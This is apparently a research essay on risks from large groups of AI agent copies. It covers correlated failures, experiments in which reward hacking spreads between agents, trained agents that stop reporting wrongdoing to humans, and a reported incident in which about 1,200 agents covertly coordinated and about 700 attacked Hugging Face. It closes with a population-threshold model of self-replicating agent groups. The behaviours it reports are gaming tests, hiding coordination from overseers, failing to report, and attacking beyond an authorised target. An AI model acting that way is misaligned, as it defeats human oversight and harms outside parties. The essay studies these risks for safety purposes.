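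The gap is smaller but still large when averaged over all types of defence. In Military Times, the researcher Francesco Schiavi cites estimates that the Gulf states spend $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spends on drones. At $20,000 each, the 941 drones the Emirates counted cost Iran about $19 million, so by that ratio the defence cost roughly $380 million to $530 million. Only 65 got through, so Iran spent about $290,000 for each one that did.

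The supply of interceptors may matter more than their cost. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reported that a month into the war, the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to everything they were known to have had before it began. Iran had launched about 4,000 drones and 1,200 ballistic missiles at them. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* concludes that the drones mattered less for the direct military damage they caused than for disrupting infrastructure and making the defenders use up expensive weapons. A drone can use up those weapons even if it never reaches its target.

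Defenders can mass-produce cheap machines too. The defence analyst Kelly Grieco told Middle East Eye that Ukraine also relied on Patriots against Shaheds at first, but soon turned to guns and other cheaper methods. By early 2026, Ukrainian firms could make up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and in February these drones accounted for 70% of the Shahed interceptions around Kyiv, according to Just Security. This counts against the premise that defences grow more slowly than attacks.

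Large numbers do not guarantee success for the defence either. Delo.ua (2026) reported in August that, in one review of more than 300 Ukrainian interceptor-drone crews, over half had not shot down any attack drones that year.

High interception rates raise the attacker's cost for each drone that gets through. Libertad Digital gives a price of about $1,500 for a basic Molniya, one of Russia's short-range attack drones. If defenders stop 91% of them, Russia has to launch about 11 for each one that gets through, at a cost of about $16,500.

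### How much harm have they done?

Cheap, crude drones have become the main weapon on the battlefield. They accounted for 80% of the personnel, vehicles and equipment that Ukrainian forces destroyed in 2025, according to officials cited in Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. Drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets that year, about one for every five drones Ukraine made, although many of those drones were used for other purposes or remained unused.

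Even so, drones have not replaced other forces. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) find in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that drones work alongside artillery and other weapons, and that Russia has struggled to turn its greater ability to suppress Ukrainian troops into decisive breakthroughs. This fits the embodiment objection, because machines that can destroy a position cannot necessarily occupy it. Ground robots may eventually change that. Ukraine's forces received nearly 15,000 of them in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent (2025).

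The harm to civilians is severe. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records 372 verified civilian deaths in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones caused 177 of them, and short-range drones caused 68. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026) reports that attacks on power plants that month temporarily left 600,000 people in Kyiv without electricity.

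These figures are far below those used in models of mass killing. Even if drones caused all 177 of the long-range deaths, they killed fewer than three people for every hundred strike drones that Russia launched in October, compared with 50 per hundred in Aguirre's estimate. At the October rate, killing a million people would take about 37 million drones. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). At that pace, launching 37 million would take more than 500 years.

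The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aguirre. Russia aims many of its long-range drones at power plants and other infrastructure, the UN counts only the civilian deaths it can verify, and nobody has made large-scale use of the kind of autonomous weapon he describes. A military that sent such weapons to kill as many civilians as possible would probably cause far more deaths per drone. But the war shows that defences, failures and distance can keep the number of deaths far below an estimate based on the price of a drone.

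### Short and long campaigns

An attack drone can usually strike only once, so it is a kind of ammunition. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month. At that rate, a stock of a million would last a hundred brigades four months, and after that they would depend on new production.

Drone production needs buildings, materials, electricity and workers, so machines that could only fly and explode could not do it themselves. Russia has greatly enlarged its drone factory at Alabuga, and early in 2026 a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for the drones' carbon-fibre parts, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi. Ukraine's output depends on a record state budget.

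Reusable robots would last longer, but they would still need repair before long. In the fleet of 96 robots described earlier, a robot broke down every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 hours of work for each robot. Without repairs, about half the fleet would have stopped within a day of continuous work. Copies running in data centres also need power and maintenance, so a campaign that destroyed the electricity grid would soon shut them down.

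In a short campaign, a clumsy system can use machines that people have already built and charged. Its poor vision and movement matter less than how many machines it has and how quickly defenders respond. Defenders can also be weakest in the first weeks, as in the Gulf, where they started with expensive interceptors and had little time to replace them.

A long campaign requires either people to keep the factories running or robots that can do all the work, from mining and transport to assembly and repair. A government at war has such people, so it can use weak machines for years. Without human support, machines would have to do irreversible harm before their stocks ran out, and the drones of 2026 are far from able to do that directly.

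Such machines might do serious harm indirectly by starting a larger war. Turchin warns that a country could blame the wrong enemy for an anonymous drone attack, and Aguirre fears that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a clash faster than people could stop it. Maas and colleagues see a significantly higher risk of global catastrophe from the interaction of military AI and nuclear weapons than from drone swarms. In a larger war, people would supply the factories, repairs and more destructive weapons.

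## Do copies share faults as well as skills?

When a developer sends new weights to a fleet of robots, every robot gets the same new skill and any faults the weights contain. Copies of one system therefore tend to fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure. This tendency makes large groups of copies more dangerous in some ways and easier to stop in others.

Correlation changes how many copies fail at once, but not how often each one fails. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a program to control their emergency power. Each program fails on one day in a hundred, and the region can cope with up to five failures at a time. If the programs fail independently, more than five fail together on about one day in 1,900. If they are copies that always fail under the same conditions, all 100 fail together on one day in a hundred. The average is one failure a day in both cases.

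### How often copies fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often pairs of language-model agents failed the same missions. When both agents used the same model, one failed 39.4% of its missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did (2,177 of 2,418), compared with about 24% if their failures had been independent, so a second copy was of little use as a backup. In some tests the second agent continued the first one's work, so one bad start could have spoiled both results. But the agents also tended to fail together when they never saw each other's output.

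Different models also tend to fail together, as noted earlier. Even for models from different vendors, where the link was weakest, one agent's odds of failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Safety engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping they will make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with 48 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. It recorded 429 cases in which at least two versions failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

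The limit described earlier on averaging correlated forecasts also applies to copies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market of ten was right slightly less often than a single agent (67.6% against 70.2%).

Some of this agreement may come from the tasks rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will often fail together if some questions are hard for everyone. For example, if each model fails 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard, then each fails 40% overall. Multiplying 40% by 40% suggests that both will fail on 16% of questions, but two unrelated models would both fail on 25%. A joint failure is equally bad for someone who relies on a backup,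 whatever its cause, but switching to a different model will not help if the tasks are the cause.

### Few models behind many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains why shared faults could become common across many companies' systems. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so a small number of similar models are likely to power many agents. Those agents would share the models' security weaknesses, biases and ways of failing. Even models from different developers may be alike, because they learn from overlapping data and sometimes from one another's output.

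When agents share a model, an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million.

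Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents overloaded a shared resource, as they did in Johnson's game. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests to a system that accepted only 117.

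In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time. This result contrasts with an argument described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that a player who expects a near-identical opponent to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate.

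Zarov and colleagues found that copies of Avalon-M1 became less willing to rely on one another as training went on. In one game, each agent could take a risk that paid off only if at least six of the eight took it, or choose a smaller, guaranteed reward. The share that took the risk fell from 98% to 56%. Although all eight agents had the same weights, they increasingly focused on the safety of the guaranteed reward in their written reasoning.

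### One remedy for every copy

Shared faults are easier to fix if one organisation controls all the copies. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robot taxi slowed down at a flooded stretch of road but did not stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), US regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars with the same driving systems had the defect. Waymo had given them all an interim software update by the end of 20 April, much sooner than the same fault could have been corrected in 3,791 human drivers.

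In an earlier power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams because they all relied on the company for help in the same way, but shared control let the company end the problem. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars got through 7,000 unlit traffic signals but sometimes asked the company to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked that Waymo could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that Waymo then told the whole fleet to pull over and park.

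An outside defender cannot send updates to an attacker's copies, but can still exploit the habits they share, as the mail filter does with the fraud program's wording. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents browsed a feed of 48 news items in random order. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few, even when items near the bottom showed strong signs of popularity. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the order could steer the whole group. A defender who controls what hostile copies see could steer them in the same way, for example by placing decoys where they look first.

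Such a defence works only until the attacker changes the copies, and the attacker can update them all as easily as Waymo updated its cars. Defenders can also share a weakness. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same mail filter, which has a 10% chance of missing any new wording. An attacker who tries ten unrelated wordings has about a 65% chance of finding one that gets past the filter at all 1,000 companies. If each company had its own independent filter with the same miss rate, each wording would get through at about 100 companies.

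*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends using more varied models, watching for agents that behave alike, and releasing updates gradually. Gradual release lets a developer catch a new fault before every copy has it. But it delays the repair of old faults, and Waymo would have fixed its cars more slowly if it had updated them in stages.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Copies can also acquire a bad habit by means other than their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is marked. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in, and recorded the design and predictions before each experiment.

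Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could, for example, write a program that gave the wrong answer for that test's input. Software flagged suspicious programs, and language models then checked them without knowing which condition each agent had been in.

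In the first 14 experiments, all the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled each program accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

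In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept any program that passed the tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

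A single accepted cheat had a large effect on several models.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Copies can therefore share a good habit as reliably as a bad one, and a team of only this model would probably have stopped the cheating from spreading, at least on this kind of task.

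Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. The evidence supports both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record showed it had been accepted, but most still copied it when the record showed it had been rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

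In another experiment, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats went on to cheat. These agents were also copies of the model, but their job was to pass the tests rather than review programs. Copies may be better at checking one another for broken rules than for mistakes they all overlook, but catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other copies can still see it.

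The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record if the agent stayed in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the text in the agent's context, since the weights never changed and a new conversation largely removed the habit. Vaid leaves open whether training a model on records of accepted cheats would make the habit permanent, in which case every copy of that model would have it.

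Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had written in the round before, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the 64 honest agents said nothing, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

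The comparison between neighbours is weaker causal evidence than the team experiments. Vaid planted only one cheater in each network, so most agents' exposure to cheating depended on what their neighbours happened to do. Seeing honest programs fail also encouraged some agents to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings worked best when they came early. In one experiment with a single unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds.

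All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so we can't tell from the results how often such a cheat would arise and spread in ordinary work. An accepted cheat also increased cheating in two small open models with 8 billion weights each, so the effect does not require a leading model. But the agents must be able to read and imitate one another's work. The fraud program's copies exchange nothing, so they can't pick up habits this way.

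### Avalon-M1: refusing without reporting

One might hope that at least one agent in a large group would warn a human about a plan it refused to join. Zarov and colleagues tested this with Avalon-M1, the model they had trained for teamwork. They put teams in three invented scenarios at ten points during training, running each scenario 30 times at each point.

In the first scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee. None of the 2,400 agents did, though most considered it in their reasoning. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report, and at least 99% refused at every point in training. In the third, the agents faced pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack, and none took part.

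Reporting to humans changed much more.

| Scenario | Early in training | Lowest point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Falsified report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The decline lasted in the first and third scenarios. In the second, reporting recovered to 68% shortly before the end of training and then slipped again, so the overall change was not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. At the end of training, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 70% of the cyberattack runs, but none did.

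Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model learned to look within its team because training never rewarded it for contacting anyone outside. They did not isolate the cause because they lacked the computing power to train a comparable model on the same tasks without teams. Another study they cite found that single agents also report less when tasks are more complex or offer more alternatives to reporting, so teamwork may not be the cause.

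Whatever the cause, one round of training changed every copy on the team. If eight people each had an independent 20% chance of reporting a crime, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would report it. Eight copies that have all learned not to report crimes would not provide that protection.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A much larger group of agents acted together without permission in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended them to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with staff from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, mostly about how to cheat on the test. About 700 later took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI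 models and datasets.

Most of these agents were copies of one model. In a summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Many of the agents also had the same problem, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks they could not complete honestly. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined it, whereas people in the same position would probably have been more divided.

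The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they still duplicated work and sometimes clashed.

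The agents pooled what they learned through messages, without any change to their weights. When one agent found a way to proceed, another checked it and posted the result, and hundreds then dropped other work to build on it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes how the agent that started the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget left, so its findings remained available after it could no longer use them itself.

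None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a human, and only a handful considered it. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none did would have been about one in 170,000. A program that recruits more copies of itself may avoid the growing risk of exposure that the program in the earlier example faces with each human helper it adds.

### What the group added

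METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. An agent on its own could not run some experiments because they risked ruining its attempt at the test. In a group, one agent could take that risk and others could use the result. That agent had little to lose when its budget was nearly used up or it thought it had already failed.

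But METR did not run the same task with isolated agents for comparison, and it cautions that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the test's scoring system but did not find one during the period METR studied. Some of their coordination may have distracted them from that goal.

A controlled test by Anthropic shows more clearly what sharing adds. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum where they could compare notes. Agents using Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents on the same model, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. Much of the gap arose because the cooperating agents could search anywhere. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The two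 groups had only 12 flaws in common, so cooperation helped mainly by leading agents to different parts of the code.

The choice of model made a large difference too. Cooperating agents on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, found 41 flaws. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also highly capable. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had allowed some of them far more tokens for reasoning than its public products offer. Their success is therefore poor evidence of what 1,200 copies of a weak system could do.

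Sharing could still help weak copies a lot if a discovery is hard to make but easy to reuse. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, had a 63% chance of at least one success. If a successful copy shares its method, all 1,000 can use it, instead of only about one on average. But sharing does not help if the method is too difficult for the other copies to follow.

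## Can tests on a few copies miss a danger that needs many?

A developer who tests one copy of a system, or a small team, learns what a group of that size can do. A much larger group may be able to do more, as METR concluded about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The most worrying case is the population threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model, because a developer who tested a group below it would find nothing wrong.

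### When a group grows

The model counts only active agents that can help with later unauthorised attempts to add more agents, so a stored file of weights does not count. The group also loses agents, for example when their computing budget runs out or somebody finds them and shuts them down.

Suppose the agents make their attempts in rounds. In each round the group loses a share m of its agents, and a successful attempt adds g new agents for each agent behind it. If N agents work separately, each with a chance q of success, the group gains gqN agents per round on average and loses mN. It grows if

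q > m/g

The percentage growth rate does not depend on the number of agents. If they succeed too rarely, a million agents will dwindle at the same percentage rate as ten.

If the agents cooperate, they make one joint attempt per round, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents. A success benefits all of them, so the group grows if

p(N) > m/g

The right-hand side is the critical success rate, pcrit. For example, if a success doubles the group (g = 1) and the group loses a fifth of its agents each round (m = 0.2), pcrit is 20%. A small group may fall short of that rate while a large one exceeds it.

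Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect. Where animals depend heavily on one another, a population can die out below a certain size and grow above it. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

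### The threshold formula

To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level multiplies the number of paths, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each level solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Doubling the group then always adds the same depth, and so removes the same fraction of the remaining failures:

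p(N) = 1 − (1 − pref)(N/Nref)^(−b)

Nref is the size of a group that somebody has tested, pref is its success rate, and b measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to pcrit gives the size at which the group stops shrinking and starts to grow:

Ncrit = Nref × ((1 − pref)/(1 − pcrit))^(1/b)

In the paper's example, a laboratory has tested 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time. With b at 0.035, each doubling of the number of agents removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The formula multiplies the 16 agents by (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 28.9, which gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The table shows average gains and losses if a success doubles the group and a fifth of the agents disappear in each round.

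| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per round | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 16.3% | 21 | 26 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

The laboratory would see a group losing agents twice as fast as it gained them, and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe in this respect. The change at 463 agents is gradual, though. A group of 1,000 grows by only about 2% per round and a group of 10,000 by about 8%, so defenders could have time to respond if they noticed the growth.

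### Small changes move the threshold a long way

The exponent 1/b is about 29 in this example, so a slight change in the other numbers has a very large effect.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration helps half as much (b = 0.0175) | about 13,400 |
| Collaboration helps twice as much (b = 0.07) | about 86 |
| Loss rate 10% higher (pcrit = 0.22) | about 950 |
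| Loss rate twice as high (pcrit = 0.40) | about 1.7 million |
| The 16 agents succeed 12% of the time, not 10% | about 240 |

Defenders could raise the threshold about 3,700-fold by removing agents twice as fast, or by halving what the group gains from each success. But if they lapsed slightly and the loss rate fell by 10%, the threshold would drop to about 230.

It also means that a calculated threshold is not reliable as a safe limit. If the laboratory ran its test 100 times and the 16 agents succeeded in 10, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The threshold would be roughly 2,170 at the low rate and 32 at the high one.

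The value of b is uncertain too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares one agent with teams of agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% alone and 74.3% as a team of four. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results for 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort, and got values of b from 0.025 to 0.069. In their example, those values would put the threshold anywhere from about 1,780 down to 88. On a test of difficult web searches, b was higher, from 0.113 to 0.328. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and neither test measures whether agents can increase their own numbers, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the formula is not obviously wrong.

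A larger experiment shows how far off such a forecast can be. In the Agensh results on pandoc, the trend from one to 128 agents implies that a team would need about 3,500 agents to pass 60% of the tests. The result for 1,024 agents was only about two points below that trend, but the slower gains between 128 and 1,024 agents imply that the team would need about 16,000.

### Where the assumptions may fail

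Crawley and Tanaka want to show that a threshold follows from a few reasonable assumptions, which they set out so that others can challenge them. They do not claim that any current group of agents is near a threshold, or that their numbers describe a real system.

One assumption is that useful work keeps pace with the number of agents. If agents duplicate one another's searches, so that doubling the group adds only about 65% more useful work, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to 1,714. On SEC-Bench Pro, 16 agents wrote only about 4.5 times as many tokens as one. If useful work grew that slowly, the threshold would be about 8,100. (A value of b measured directly from groups of different sizes already includes this loss.)

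Work may also stop growing altogether as agents are added, for instance because one coordinator has to read every report. With such a bottleneck, the model's threshold is about 550 agents, but no group can grow if b is below roughly 0.026. In another version of the model, agents in large groups interfere with each other so much that adding more reduces the useful work, and only groups of between about 761 and 2,610 agents grow. Agents could escape this upper limit by splitting into smaller groups.

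The formula also implies that enough agents will eventually succeed at anything, so it would give a threshold of about 9,400 even if the 16 agents never succeeded. This is hard to accept for a weak system, since some tasks may be impossible for every copy. If half of the cases were impossible for any number of agents, the threshold in the original example would be about 59,000 instead of 463. If 80% or more were impossible, there would be no threshold.

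Resources can run out, but the model assumes that each success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, as if every member could use it to bring in others. If a success never added more than 100 agents, a group of 500 that lost a fifth of its members per round would have to succeed every time just to stay the same size.

Larger groups may be easier to detect, which would raise the loss rate as the group grew. In the example, each doubling raises the success rate by about two percentage points. If each doubling also attracted enough attention to raise pcrit by three points, the success rate would never reach pcrit. The July incident supports both sides. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, agents had been leaving one another messages since May without anyone at OpenAI noticing. They gave themselves away on 4 July, when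 changes they had made to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI removed their message board, but the agents built another within days.

The growth equation also tracks averages, which can mislead when the group succeeds or fails as a whole. With the gains and losses in the first table, 463 agents become about 833 after a success and about 370 after a failure. The average is still 463, but in five typical rounds, with one success and four failures, the group shrinks to about 340. A typical group grows only if the success rate is above about 27.5%, which requires some 7,800 agents. The difference between 463 and 7,800 shrinks if the group gains and loses agents in smaller steps. A run of early successes could also carry a smaller group past the threshold.

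Most of these corrections are reassuring because they raise the threshold or remove it, but better collaboration would lower it. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. Such training could increase b even if each agent were no more capable alone, and a test of a single copy would not show the change.

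### What developers have tested

Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, while about 10,000 of its agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. The tasks are different, but the second group was more than 600 times as large.

Anthropic has tested groups of more than 16 agents. Its search for software flaws, described earlier, used 45 cooperating agents, but it used only one group size, so it doesn't show how success changes with the number of agents. In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their contributions into the finished program. The share fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and merged few of them.

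Newer models did much better. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of one another's files, while agents on Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The effect of group size therefore depends on the model, which supports Crawley and Tanaka's advice to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

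Some problems appear in much smaller groups. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and without being told about the others, they began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, but most of those between copies of the two oldest models ended by force or never ended. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. With most models, the group chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Testing one copy can overestimate what a group can do as well as underestimate it.

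Developers' safety frameworks mostly focus on assessing the model. For example, the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to "covered models". This wording leaves room for group tests, since a developer can assess a model by running many copies of it. But the number of copies depends on the deployment, and the same model may run as one agent for one customer and a thousand for another.

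OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed autonomous replication, the ability to replicate without human help, only as a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. By contrast, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and required safeguards when a model reached set levels. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company is preparing a new version of the framework.

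System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, cover some group behaviour. Anthropic lists coordination of multiple agents among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would follow improper instructions that other agents had left on a message board. According to the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test, also based on the Hugging Face incident, which checked whether a model would attack something outside its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

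These tests are useful because a group cannot spread a bad plan if its members refuse to take part. But they measure how willing a model is to join in, while the population threshold depends on what a willing group could achieve. The improvement may also be limited, according to the forum post, because the largest gains came in tests resembling the July incident and more realistic tests still showed comparable misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

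Since the incident, OpenAI has also begun using groups of agents as testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This comes closer to what Crawley and Tanaka want, because it tests a group's ability directly. To estimate a threshold, OpenAI would also have to measure how success changes with team size.

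Outside assessors could help with such measurements. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give four organisations deep access to its models and systems. Their work includes looking for covert misbehaviour, checking the company's monitoring and reviewing its alignment tests, but the article doesn't mention any study of group size. But official guidance has started to address groups. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

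### Enlarging groups step by step

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which a developer would increase the number of agents gradually and stay below the estimated threshold. They also propose "ecological red teaming", in which the developer would first run larger groups in a controlled environment and measure how their success rate changes, how many agents each success could add, and how quickly defenders would remove them. They ask laboratories to share the results for oversight.

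The Navier–Stokes run shows why the order of these steps matters. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that the run began only four days into a new model's training, when nobody could have known whether 10,000 copies of it would behave well. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout. Pacing is meant to show in advance whether a group that large could defeat those safeguards, which limit what misbehaving copies can do.

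Large tests are expensive, and measuring a success rate takes many attempts. At the price Willison used, a hundred attempts on the scale of the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $650 million. The same number of tokens from a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost about $6.5 million.

Another problem is that small increases in group size are safer but may show almost nothing until the group has doubled several times. In the example, going from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. A tester would need about 3,300 attempts at each size for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Going straight from 16 to 256 agents raises the rate to 18.3%, and detecting that increase with the same probability takes only about 270 attempts at each size. Although the groups are larger, the whole experiment uses less than half as much agent time.

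These tests can be dangerous too, because a developer has to assemble a large group to find out what it can do. The July attack grew out of a cybersecurity test. It seems sensible to require stronger containment each time the group grows, and to stop if the agents get further than expected. But even a well-contained test cannot fully measure the loss rate, which depends on how quickly defenders elsewhere would find the agents.

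A limit on the number of agents is also useless if the developer counts the wrong group. The relevant number is how many agents can communicate with one another. The agents in the July incident were supposed to work separately, so anyone counting the agents assigned to each task would have recorded many groups of one. Blocking communication that a task does not need is an easier precaution than measuring the threshold precisely. Agents that truly cannot communicate fall under the independent case, where they grow in number only if each is capable enough alone.

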